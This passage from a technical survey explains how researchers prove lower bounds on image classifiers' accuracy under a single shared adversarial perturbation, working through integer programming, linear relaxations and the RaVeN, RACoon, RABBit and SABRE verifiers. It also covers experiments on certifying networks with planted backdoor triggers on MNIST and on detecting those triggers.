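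Worst-case shared accuracy reveals a weakness to perturbations only if many images share it. Suppose each image is the same distance from a single flat boundary, and the shortest directions from the images to their boundaries are all perpendicular to one another. A shared perturbation three times as long as that distance then fools at most nine images, however many are in the set. Worst-case shared accuracy on a large set can therefore be close to 100% even if an attacker who chooses a separate perturbation for each image could fool them all.

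## Proving a lower bound with linear bounds and integer programming

An attack shows how much damage one perturbation does, but a lower bound on worst-case accuracy has to hold for every perturbation within the budget. There are infinitely many, so a proof has to cover them all at once. Ideally, it would give the exact worst case. This is sometimes feasible for one image at a time, but it soon becomes impractical when many images share a perturbation.

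### Why the exact value is out of reach

A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and it passes that input through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the network's scores are weighted sums of the pixel values. Finding the most damaging perturbation is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. But if only 50 ReLUs could be in either state, there are about a thousand trillion combinations, too many to solve one by one.

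*Reluplex* (2017), which describes an early program for verifying networks, states that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is easy to check but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that it can be solved efficiently if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU states.

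NP-completeness is a statement about the hardest cases, and some networks are much easier. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the exact question into a mixed integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and x is known to lie between l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, these constraints describe the ReLU exactly:

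y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u · a,  y ≤ x − l · (1 − a),  a = 0 or 1

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and when a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU's state is certain, so a is unnecessary. *SART* (2026), a paper on reducing the number of these yes-or-no variables, still starts from nearly the same encoding.

For one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, an average of 121 ReLUs per image were uncertain. Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image, at about 3.5 seconds each, and found that the network's per-input robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. A second network with the same layout but different training had an average of 546 uncertain ReLUs per image. Checking it took 136 seconds per image, and about 3% of the images were still unsettled at the time limit.

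These calculations treat each image as a separate problem. With a shared perturbation, the program needs a copy of the network for each image, and all the copies depend on the same v. For 100 images, the second network would need about 54,600 yes-or-no variables in a single problem, instead of 546 in each of 100 problems. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, so the combined problem may take far more than 100 times as long. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* calls this exact approach practically infeasible even for small networks.

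### Triggers that must work on every input

The problem gets harder still if the images come from a whole region of possible inputs and not from a list. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied this for backdoor triggers that overwrite certain pixels. Compare these two questions:

- **A finite set:** is there a perturbation v that makes the network misclassify at least m of the images x₁, …, xₙ?
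- **A region:** is there a trigger t such that, for every input x in the region, the network gives x with the trigger the attacker's label?

The first question is only whether a suitable perturbation exists, and we can check a proposed one by running the network n times. The second is whether there is a trigger that works for every input in a region. The region contains far too many inputs to try, so checking even one proposed trigger means solving a verification problem that is itself hard.

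Wurm proved that the second question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes with NP on its first level. So no method can always detect triggers with a reasonable number of calls to an ordinary robustness verifier, unless the upper levels of the hierarchy collapse, which most complexity theorists doubt. The question about a finite set is still on the first level, because n images only add n copies of the network.

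The result applies to triggers whose pixel values come from a finite list. It is an open question whether the problem is equally hard for triggers with arbitrary real values. The trigger must also work on every input in the region, whereas a universal perturbation only has to work on many. Like NP-completeness, the result describes the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to check.

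### Two lines around a ReLU

Zeng and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no variables for neurons by giving up exactness. They use a linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, describe a widely used version called CROWN. For an uncertain ReLU, the lines are:

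- Upper line: y ≤ u · (x − l) / (u − l)
- Lower line: y ≥ α · x, for some α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. If x lies between −1 and 1, this line is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, it allows y to be as high as 0.5, although the true value is 0. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the error at the same point is 0.05. Larger perturbation budgets widen the interval of each neuron's possible inputs, which makes the bounds looser. When the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, a single line describes the ReLU exactly.

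The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that no slope is best over the whole interval, and that choosing tighter lines for individual neurons can make the final bound looser.

### From the last layer back to the perturbation

The method next combines the lines into a lower bound on a margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. It replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a weighted sum of the inputs to those ReLUs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The method repeats the replacement one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. It also needs l and u for every neuron, which it can find by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers first.

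Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated these steps for general network structures. Their software lets the user choose which quantities may vary. Zeng and colleagues hold each image fixed and let only the perturbation vary, which gives a bound for each image i and each rival class j:

margin of image i over class j ≥ aᵢⱼ · v + bᵢⱼ, for every v within the budget

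Here aᵢⱼ lists one coefficient for each pixel value, aᵢⱼ · v is the sum of the perturbation's values weighted by those coefficients, and bᵢⱼ is a constant. A CIFAR-10 image has nine of these bounds, each with 3,072 coefficients, and the neurons no longer appear in them.

We can work through this for the four-image example, in which the perturbation is a single number d between −1 and 1. Suppose that the network computes d with two ReLUs, as ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d). This always equals d, so the true margins are the same as before. Image C has the margin 0.8 + ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d). Using a lower line with slope 0, the first ReLU is at least 0. By the upper line, the second is at most (1 − d)/2. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − (1 − d)/2, or 0.3 + 0.5d. The other three bounds follow in the same way:

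| Image | True margin | Proved lower bound | The bound is positive when | Lowest value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat) | 0.5 + d | 0.5d | d > 0 | −0.5 |
| B (dog) | 0.5 − d | −0.5d | d < 0 | −0.5 |
| C (cat) | 0.8 + d | 0.3 + 0.5d | d > −0.6 | −0.2 |
| D (dog) | 0.8 − d | 0.3 − 0.5d | d < 0.6 | −0.2 |

The network actually labels C correctly whenever d is above −0.8, but the bound proves this only when d is above −0.6.

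### What separate minimisation loses

An ordinary verifier would now find the lowest value of each bound separately. For a budget ε in the largest-pixel-change norm, this takes one line of arithmetic:

lowest value = b − ε · (|a₁| + |a₂| + … )

The worst perturbation for that bound moves each pixel value by ε against the sign of its coefficient. If the bound's lowest value is positive for every rival class, the verifier has certified the image, meaning it has proved that no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. As explained earlier, the share of certified images is also a lower bound on worst-case shared accuracy.

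In the example, all four lowest values are negative, so the verifier certifies nothing and the bound is 0%. But the cats' bounds are lowest at d = −1 and the dogs' at d = 1, so the calculation uses two different perturbations at once.

If we keep the bounds as functions of d, we can count how many are positive at each value. The bounds for A and C are positive at d = 1, those for B and D at d = −1, and those for C and D at d = 0. At least two are positive for every d, which proves that accuracy is at least 50%, the true worst case. This proof uses the same four lines that gave 0% before.

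### The integer program

With thousands of pixel values and many rival classes, nobody can count the positive bounds at every v by hand, so Zeng and colleagues use an MILP to find the lowest count. Write Lᵢⱼ for the bound aᵢⱼ · v + bᵢⱼ. The program is:

minimise (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n, subject to:

1. ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε
2. Every qᵢ and every sᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, and for each image exactly one sᵢⱼ is 1.
3. Lᵢⱼ · sᵢⱼ − τ · (1 − sᵢⱼ) ≤ Lᵢₖ, for each image i and all rival classes j and k
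4. −τ · (1 − qᵢ) ≤ the sum of Lᵢⱼ · sᵢⱼ over all rival classes j ≤ τ · qᵢ, for each image i

The variable sᵢⱼ is 1 if j is the most dangerous rival class for image i under v, and 0 otherwise. Constraint 3 ensures that the class with sᵢⱼ = 1 has the lowest bound. The constant τ is large enough that the constraint has no effect on classes with sᵢⱼ = 0.

The variable qᵢ is 1 if the bounds prove that image i is labelled correctly under this v, and 0 otherwise. Exactly one sᵢⱼ is 1 for each image, so the sum in constraint 4 is the lowest bound. qᵢ must be 1 if that bound is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the bound is exactly zero, the constraints allow either value, but minimisation gives qᵢ = 0, so the image correctly counts as unproved.

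The products of Lᵢⱼ and sᵢⱼ are nonlinear, since both factors depend on unknowns. But because sᵢⱼ can only be 0 or 1, a standard substitution turns each product into linear constraints without adding more binary variables.

With ten classes, each image needs one q and nine s variables. A set of 100 images therefore needs 1,000 variables, compared with about 54,600 for the exact encoding of the larger example above. A network with ten times as many neurons would still need 1,000, because the straight lines have already replaced every uncertain ReLU. However, a larger network takes longer to bound, and its bounds are usually looser.

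We can often make the program smaller by leaving out images that a verifier can certify separately. As Xu and Singh explain, these images are also safe from every shared perturbation, so we can count them as correct. If the verifier certifies 40 of 100 images, 600 variables remain.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Zeng and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on MNIST and two residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, on CIFAR-10. For each, they certified 100 randomly chosen images and averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds. They compared their method with certification of each image separately, using the software by Xu and colleagues in both cases. Some networks had ordinary training. Others had adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. These are some of the results:

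| Network | Training | Budget | Each image separately | Shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4-layer (MNIST) | Ordinary | 4/255 | 93.33% | 95.33% |
| Conv-4-layer (MNIST) | Ordinary | 8/255 | 40.67% | 52.0% |
| Conv-4-layer (MNIST) | Adversarial | 32/255 | 54.33% | 67.0% |
| Conv-big (MNIST) | Ordinary | 4/255 | 41.67% | 45.33% |
| Conv-big (MNIST) | Ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-2B (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 3/255 | 28.67% | 33.00% |
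| ResNet-4B (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 1/255 | 51.00% | 54.67% |
| ResNet-4B (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The gain is largest at intermediate budgets. When the budget is small, analyzing each image separately already certifies most images, so there is little to gain. When it is large, the straight lines are so loose that the bounds prove nothing under some perturbation, and accounting for the shared perturbation can't help. The largest gain in the main experiments is 12.67 points, for the adversarially trained Conv-4-layer network at 32/255.

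The size of each gain is uncertain because there were only three runs. For the Conv-4-layer network at 8/255, both scores have standard deviations of 6 to 7 points. But the shared analysis cannot score lower than the separate analysis if both use the same images and the same linear bounds, because it counts every image that the separate analysis certifies.

*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* repeated the comparison on 14 combinations of network and budget, with its usual sets of 10 or 20 images. The method of Zeng and colleagues gained 2.9 points on average and 9.5 at most, and gained nothing in three of the 14 cases. Smaller gains were expected because the comparison of set sizes showed that gains shrink with fewer images.

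The CIFAR-10 budgets in the table are well below the usual 8/255. Zeng and colleagues left ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks out of this comparison because they are very vulnerable even at 1/255. They also describe handling ImageNet models as an open problem, because calculating the linear bounds takes too much computation. The method therefore can't provide lower bounds to compare with the ImageNet attacks described earlier.

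### Planted backdoor triggers

The proof also covers additive backdoor triggers within the budget, so Zeng and colleagues tested it on a small MNIST network, planting the triggers by altering 20% of the training images.

One trigger was a faint pattern that changed no pixel value by more than 5/255. In the network with this backdoor, certified accuracy fell sharply before the budget reached 5/255, far more than in the same network trained on clean data. If a trigger sends every image to one of ten equally common classes, the network classifies only the images in that class correctly, so its accuracy is about 10%. No sound method can then prove a higher worst-case accuracy at a budget that allows the trigger.

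The other trigger was a full-strength BadNets-type patch, which changed pixel values by up to 255/255. The network with this trigger had the same certified accuracy as the clean network. At small budgets, the proof doesn't cover the trigger. A budget large enough to include it would let an attacker turn any image into almost anything, so the bound would be useless for any network.

Zeng and colleagues could see the drop in certified accuracy, even for the faint trigger, because they had a clean network for comparison. Someone who downloads a network usually has no clean version to compare it with, so a low certified accuracy might come from a backdoor, an ordinary weakness or a loose bound.

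For stronger triggers, Zeng and colleagues tried a different test that needs the suspect training data. They used adversarial training to train ten new networks on the data, then calculated certified accuracy for each class, using random noise as the inputs. The attacker's target class had a noticeably high certified accuracy, which rose with the share of altered images. Two other kinds of backdoor gave similar results. The test is useful for detecting a backdoor, but it uses noise and newly trained networks, so it doesn't bound the original network's accuracy on real images.

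### Sound but incomplete

A verification method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Zeng and colleagues' method is sound because each straight line is on the correct side of its ReLU and the MILP finds the lowest count over all allowed perturbations. It is incomplete because there is a gap between the lines and the ReLUs they bound.

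Because of this gap, the method can certify 0% accuracy even when the network is partly robust. Images A and B from the example have bounds of 0.5d and −0.5d. For these two images alone, neither bound is positive at d = 0, so the method certifies 0%, but the true worst-case accuracy is 50%. The MILP would return d = 0 as the worst perturbation, although it leaves the images unaltered and the network labels both correctly. A perturbation from the MILP therefore may not be a successful attack, and a researcher has to run the network with it to check.

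Tjeng and colleagues compared incomplete methods with exact answers for single images. For an MNIST network at a budget of 0.4, an earlier method based on linear relaxation had guaranteed a per-input robust accuracy of 37.5%, while the exact figure was 51.0%. This case favoured the earlier method, because the network had been trained to make that method's bounds tighter. On small networks without such training, the smallest harmful perturbation was more than twice as large as the best lower bound from an incomplete method.

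*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) likewise treats the share of inputs that an incomplete method certifies as a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Splitting uncertain neurons into their two states and bounding each case can resolve some of the remaining inputs, but it takes longer. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies this splitting to properties that involve several inputs.

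Incompleteness also complicates comparisons between networks. Conv-big has the lowest certified accuracy of the three MNIST networks, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that looser bounds may be the reason. Conv-big might be as robust as the smaller networks but harder to verify.

Attack results help to interpret a low bound. If an attack reduces accuracy almost to the certified value on the same images, the network's true worst-case accuracy is close to that value. If known attacks do little damage, the bound may be loose or the attacks may be weak. Zeng and colleagues ran three universal attacks on their adversarially trained MNIST networks, and accuracy always stayed above the certified value, as it must if the proofs are correct. In their comparison of defences, an undefended network had a certified accuracy of only 0.33% at a budget of 16/255, yet none of the three attacks reduced its accuracy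 below 98%. Its true worst-case accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures.

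## Tighter proofs that analyse the images together

Zeng and colleagues' method draws its straight lines for each image separately and connects the images only through the perturbation v. It therefore certifies 0% accuracy for images A and B from the running example, because their bounds are both zero at d = 0, although their true worst-case accuracy is 50%.

The slack comes from the hidden neurons. The network computes d as ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d). At d = 0 both ReLUs output 0, but the straight lines allow each output to be anything from 0 to 0.5. The bound for A uses outputs of 0 and 0.5, which make A's margin as low as possible. The bound for B uses 0.5 and 0. These two pairs of outputs can't occur together, because in this network the two neurons receive the same inputs for both images. A method that compares only the finished bounds can't detect this conflict.

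Three verifiers from 2024 reduce this slack. RaVeN tracks how each neuron's value differs between images, RACoon chooses the straight lines for several images together, and RABBit replaces some of the lines by treating a neuron's two states as separate cases.

### Tracking the difference between two images

*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) presents RaVeN, which analyses images in pairs. It bounds every neuron's value for each image and the difference between the two values. We know this difference exactly at the input layer because the attacker adds the same v to both images, so (x₁ + v) − (x₂ + v) = x₁ − x₂ for every v. The difference between two weighted sums is the weighted sum of the differences, since the biases cancel, so only the ReLUs need an approximation.

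Their worked example has two images with two pixel values each, (14, 11) and (11, 14), and a perturbation budget of 6. One neuron receives the first pixel value minus the second. This difference lies between −9 and 15 for the first image and between −15 and 9 for the second, but under any shared perturbation it is exactly 6 larger for the first image than for the second.

The next step is to bound the difference after the ReLU. If we use separate lines, the first image's upper line reaches 15, and the second image's lower line, which has a slope of 0.375 here, falls to −5.625. The two outputs could then differ by as much as 20.625. RaVeN instead uses the fact that a ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input. For any p ≥ q:

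0 ≤ ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) ≤ p − q

The outputs therefore differ by at most 6. If the sign of p − q is uncertain, RaVeN bounds the output difference with one straight line above and one below, much as other methods do for a single ReLU.

The same small network shows how much each kind of information contributes. The question is whether one perturbation can make the network mislabel both images. It can't if the better of the two margins never falls below zero (the paper counts a tie as correct). These are the lower bounds on that better margin:

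| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Each image separately | −13.25 |
| Images linked at the input | −5.306 |
| Linked at the input, with every layer's lines kept in the program | −1.564 |
| The same, plus RaVeN's bounds on differences | 0 |

Only the last bound proves 50% accuracy. Tracking the differences between the hidden neurons' outputs for A and B also proves it, even with the original, loose lines. Each hidden neuron has the same output for both images, so call the two neurons' outputs h₁ and h₂. The margins are then 0.5 + h₁ − h₂ for A and 0.5 − h₁ + h₂ for B. They add up to 1 whatever h₁ and h₂ are, so at least one margin is 0.5 or more, and that image is classified correctly.

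Banerjee and colleagues tested RaVeN on sets of five images and repeated each test 20 times. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was trained with IBP, which makes a network easier to certify. At a budget of 8/255, the separate and input-linked methods certified almost nothing for this network, while RaVeN certified 37%. Without the bounds on differences, RaVeN certified only 15%.

RaVeN's disadvantage is that it adds constraints for every neuron in every pair of images, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five images to 1,225 for 50. On the small IBP-trained network, RaVeN took 8.4 seconds per set of five images, compared with 0.5 seconds for the input-linked method. On a larger network it took about 200 seconds, including 162 for the integer program.

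### A weighted sum of margins

RACoon, the verifier in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, keeps one linear bound per margin, as Zeng and colleagues do, instead of adding constraints for every layer and pair of images. Unlike their method, it takes the shared perturbation into account when choosing the lines used to compute these bounds.

Take two images with one rival class each, and write their bounds as L₁(v) = a₁ · v + b₁ and L₂(v) = a₂ · v + b₂. We want to show that at least one of them is positive for every allowed v. The derivation has three steps:

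1. Choose weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. A weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so max(L₁(v), L₂(v)) ≥ w₁L₁(v) + w₂L₂(v).
2. The right-hand side is again a linear function of v, with coefficients w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ and constant w₁b₁ + w₂b₂.
3. Within an L∞ budget of ε, this function is lowest when every pixel value moves by ε against the sign of its combined coefficient.

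The better of the two margins is therefore never below:

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ − ε · Σₚ |w₁a₁ₚ + w₂a₂ₚ|

The sum runs over all pixel values p. If this number is positive for at least one choice of weights, no shared perturbation causes both images to be misclassified.

The formula adds the coefficients before it takes the absolute value. If brightening a pixel helps one image and hurts the other, the two coefficients have opposite signs and partly cancel. A method that minimises the bounds separately takes the absolute values first, so nothing cancels.

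The exact margins for A and B are 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, where d is between −1 and 1. Each margin alone can fall to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With equal weights, the combined coefficient of d is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−1) = 0, so the average margin is 0.5 for every d. At least one margin is therefore always 0.5 or more, and no shared perturbation makes the model misclassify both images. The bound depends on the weights. With 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, the combined coefficient is 0.5 and the bound drops to 0, and with all the weight on A it drops to −0.5.

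The same formula works for any number of images, with one weight for each.

### Why the lines have to suit the whole set

For fixed lines, linear programming duality implies that the weighted sum with the best weights gives exactly the value found by a linear program that links the images at the input. The advantage of the weighted sum is that it is differentiable, so RACoon can use gradient ascent to adjust the weights together with the slopes of the lower lines.

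The best slope for one image may be a poor choice for a pair. Suppose that another image, G, has the margin ReLU(d + 0.5) − 0.2, and pair it with B, whose margin is exactly 0.5 − d. G fails only when d is −0.3 or less, and B only when d is 0.5 or more, so no d breaks both. Whether we can prove this depends on the slope of the lower line for G's ReLU:

| Slope | Bound for G | Lowest value of that bound | Best weighted sum for G and B |
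|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 + d | −0.7 | 0.4 |

Tuning the slope for G alone gives 0, because −0.2 is better than −0.7. With that slope, G's bound is negative everywhere, and the proof for the pair fails when d is large. A slope of 1 is worse for G alone but makes the equal-weight average 0.4 for every d.

Something similar happens in real networks. For one pair of MNIST images, tuning the slopes separately gave a lower bound of −0.2 on the better margin. Linking these separately tuned lines at the input raised the bound to −0.05, which still proves nothing. Tuning the slopes jointly made the bound positive. The paper reports the same outcome for all four pairs examined, two from MNIST and two from CIFAR-10. The proof is valid even if the search doesn't find the best slopes, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound.

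### From pairs to sets of images

Larger sets of images create two practical problems. An image fails if any one of its margins is negative, so with nine rival classes there are 81 combinations of margins to rule out for two images and 6,561 for four. There are also more than a million subsets of 20 images that might be worth tuning together.

RACoon therefore tunes the slopes for only some of the images and class combinations. It first sets aside every image that an ordinary verifier can certify individually. From the rest, it picks a few whose bounds are closest to positive and tunes the slopes for small subsets of these. It then adds the resulting lines to the original ones in an integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues. Adding valid lines cannot loosen the result, so RACoon never certifies less than their method if both start from the same ordinary verifier.

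The experiments tested each network on ten random sets of images, with 20 images per set for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average certified accuracy and the average time per set for some of the networks. COLT and DiffAI, like IBP, are training methods that aim to make networks provably robust.

| Network | Budget | Each image separately | Linked at the input | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
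| MNIST, small, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% (0.02 s) | 69.0% (0.99 s) | 85.5% (2.68 s) |
| MNIST, large, DiffAI | 0.20 | 81.5% (1.85 s) | 81.5% (2.23 s) | 91.5% (7.60 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary | 1/255 | 52% (0.02 s) | 55% (3.46 s) | 58% (7.22 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, IBP | 6/255 | 17% (0.02 s) | 17% (2.76 s) | 39% (6.76 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17% (1.33 s) | 20% (3.42 s) | 25% (11.92 s) |

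For the COLT-trained MNIST network and the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, linking the images at the input gains nothing, but RACoon adds 16.5 and 22 points respectively. Over all 14 combinations of network and budget, RACoon certifies an average of 9.9 points more than the input-linked method, and always at least 3 points more. The gain depends heavily on training, averaging 17 points for the four IBP-trained networks but only 4.5 for the two with ordinary training.

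Some of this gain could come simply from tuning the slopes, which the input-linked method keeps fixed, rather than from tuning them jointly. In an appendix to the paper, joint tuning without the integer program did better than separate tuning with it, so choosing the lines for several images together helps.

### Splitting a neuron into its two states

Even the best lines enclose values that a ReLU can't produce. Branch and bound removes some of this error. The verifier picks an uncertain neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so that neuron no longer needs an approximation. If the verifier proves the property in both cases, the property holds in general. If it can't prove the property in one case, it can split another neuron within that case.

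For A and B, a single split is enough. A's margin is exactly 0.5 + d when d is at least 0, and B's margin is exactly 0.5 − d when d is at most 0. Both margins are positive in those ranges, so at least one of the two images is always classified correctly, and the verifier certifies 50% accuracy instead of the 0% certified with fixed lines.

The number of cases can double with every split, so a verifier can split only a small share of the neurons in a real network. It usually estimates how much each split would improve the bound and chooses the most promising one. RABBit, by Suresh and colleagues, uses splitting in two ways.

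One method splits neurons for several images at once and computes RACoon's weighted sum in every case. This gives strong bounds, but the number of cases multiplies across images. Four cases for each of three images make 64 combined cases, while analysing the images separately would allow about 21 cases per image for the same effort. A successful proof shows that every shared perturbation leaves at least one image in the group correctly classified. RABBit adds this fact to the final integer program as a constraint.

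The other way is to split neurons for each image separately while seeking a bound that is useful for the group. RABBit keeps the coefficients a from RACoon's jointly tuned bound fixed and uses splitting only to raise the constant b. Without splitting, a slope of 0.5 gives A the bound d. If we keep the coefficient of 1 and split on the sign of d, the margin exceeds d by 0.5 in both cases, so the bound rises to d + 0.5, which is A's true margin. The bound is still a single line that holds for the whole budget, however many cases the verifier examined, so the integer program stays small.

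Suresh and colleagues compared RABBit with RACoon and with several verifiers that analyse each image separately. They used ten sets of 50 images for each network and allowed every method up to 50 minutes per set. The third column below gives the best result from any of the verifiers that analyse images separately. SABR and CITRUS are two more training methods for provable robustness.

| Network | Budget | Best separate-image verifier | RACoon | RABBit |
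|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary | 1/255 | 62.2% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | 5/255 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small, SABR | 2/255 | 80.0% | 78.2% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small, CITRUS | 2/255 | 79.6% | 78.8% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, large, DiffAI | 2/255 | 61.6% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| MNIST, small, ordinary | 0.07 | 84.2% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| MNIST, small, DiffAI | 0.13 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 80.0% |
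| MNIST, small, SABR | 0.15 | 60.2% | 45.8% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, small, CITRUS | 0.15 | 73.0% | 44.6% | 74.6% |

RABBit certifies between 4.8 and 30.0 points more than RACoon, with an average of 15.6. Most of this gain comes from splitting neurons. The best verifiers that analyse each image separately also split neurons, and they beat RACoon on all nine networks even though they do not use the shared perturbation. RABBit certifies between 0.6 and 4.8 points more than these verifiers, with an average of 2.9, which is a better estimate of what joint analysis adds when verifiers have plenty of time to run.

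In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, RaVeN's joint analysis certified 37% on the small IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Two verifiers that split neurons but analyse each image separately certified 16% and 25%, although they took longer. The benefit of joint analysis evidently depends on the network, the budget and the number of images.

On five networks with sets of five images, RaVeN certified 0 to 3 points more accuracy than RACoon, and RABBit certified 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN.

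The percentages in the RABBit table cover only images that the network labels correctly without a perturbation. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 62.9%, so a certified 65.4% of its correctly labelled images is about 41% of all images.

### Splitting on the difference between two runs

A newer verifier, SABRE, combines branch and bound with RaVeN's differences. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (August 2026) splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in one run of the network or the other.

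Suppose this difference could be anything from −1 to 1. When it is 0, the two ReLU outputs must be equal, but RaVeN's two straight lines allow them to differ by up to 0.5 in either direction. If the verifier treats positive and negative differences as separate cases, the inequality for p ≥ q applies in each, and the error at 0 disappears. In a small example from the paper, splitting on a single neuron bounded the difference between the final outputs between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on a difference narrowed this range to between −0.067 and 0.15.

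The paper's 817 test problems concern global robustness, not resistance to universal perturbations. A network is globally robust if, for any two inputs in a region that are at most ε apart, a chosen output changes by no more than a set amount. This definition doesn't involve a set of images sharing one perturbation or a count of errors, so a proof of global robustness doesn't directly give the worst-case accuracy under a shared perturbation.

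RaVeN solved 115 of the 817 problems, and SABRE solved another 204. The better of two methods that split on single neurons solved 98 beyond RaVeN's 115. But SABRE did worse than both methods on the CIFAR-10 problems, where it added 23 and they added 28 and 31. Most of this shortfall came from problems with the smallest allowed distance between inputs. SABRE did clearly better on the networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where it added 67 and they added 12 and 9.

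These results make difference splitting promising for shared perturbations, but they don't cover that case. Two images under a shared perturbation start a fixed and often large distance apart, whereas the inputs in a global robustness problem start close together and their exact difference can vary.

### How large a network can these methods certify?

All the proofs about shared perturbations described here are for small networks and small images. The largest CIFAR-10 network in the RaVeN and RABBit experiments has 2.5 million weights and biases. SABRE's test networks have 305 to 9,518 neurons.

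The budgets are also small. The RACoon and RABBit results above for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks use a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Training for provable robustness allows larger budgets but tends to reduce clean accuracy. In Suresh and colleagues' experiments, the small DiffAI-trained network classifies only 45.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 62.9% for the ordinarily trained network of the same size.

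The RACoon and RABBit papers both state that deterministic verifiers, including their own, do not scale to networks trained on ImageNet. Bounding a very large network takes a lot of computation, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes add more because each image has 999 margins. Zeng and colleagues' integer program would need up to 100,000 yes-or-no variables for 100 images, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. For just two images, RACoon would have to consider almost a million combinations of rival classes, compared with 81 for CIFAR-10.

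Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee, by building a new classifier that adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image can't alter the result, because the noisy copies of two nearby images have almost the same distribution. The method only has to run the network, not compute linear bounds on its neurons, so the network's size is much less of an obstacle.

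Some researchers have used smoothing to verify properties that involve several inputs, but Suresh and colleagues point out that the guarantees are probabilistic and that smoothed classifiers take a lot of computation to run. The guarantees also apply only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. If smoothing certifies 60% of a set of images, then with the stated confidence, no shared perturbation within the budget reduces the smoothed classifier's accuracy on that set below 60%. The original network could still do worse, so 60% can't be used as a lower bound on its accuracy when evaluating an attack on it.

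## Training experiments: what makes networks resist shared perturbations

The attacks and proofs described so far take a finished network as given. A defender can also change the network, usually by training it on perturbed images. To defend against shared perturbations, the defender looks for weights θ that make the worst average loss under one perturbation as low as possible:

min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of (1/n) · [ L(θ, x₁ + v, y₁) + … + L(θ, xₙ + v, yₙ) ]

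Ordinary adversarial training, which is the per-input kind, gives every image its own worst perturbation:

min over θ of (1/n) · [ max L(θ, x₁ + v₁, y₁) + … + max L(θ, xₙ + vₙ, yₙ) ], with a separate maximum over ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ ε for each image

The per-input loss is an upper bound on the shared loss, so training that reduces the per-input loss also lowers that bound. But the network then has to withstand many perturbations that would each harm only one or two images, which tends to reduce clean accuracy.

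The shared objective is harder to compute than the per-input one, which splits into a small search for each image. The shared maximum involves the whole training set and changes whenever the weights change, so a full search before every weight update would be far too slow. The methods below therefore all approximate this maximum.

### Training on stored perturbations

"Universal adversarial perturbations" (2016), which introduced the idea, also tested a simple defence. Ten perturbations were computed for the VGG-F network, which was then trained for five more passes through the ImageNet training images. Each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, chosen at random and scaled to the smallest size that changed the network's label for the image.

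They then attacked the retrained network with a new perturbation, which changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7% for the original network. After they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, another new attack changed 80.0% of the labels, so the second round of retraining didn't help.

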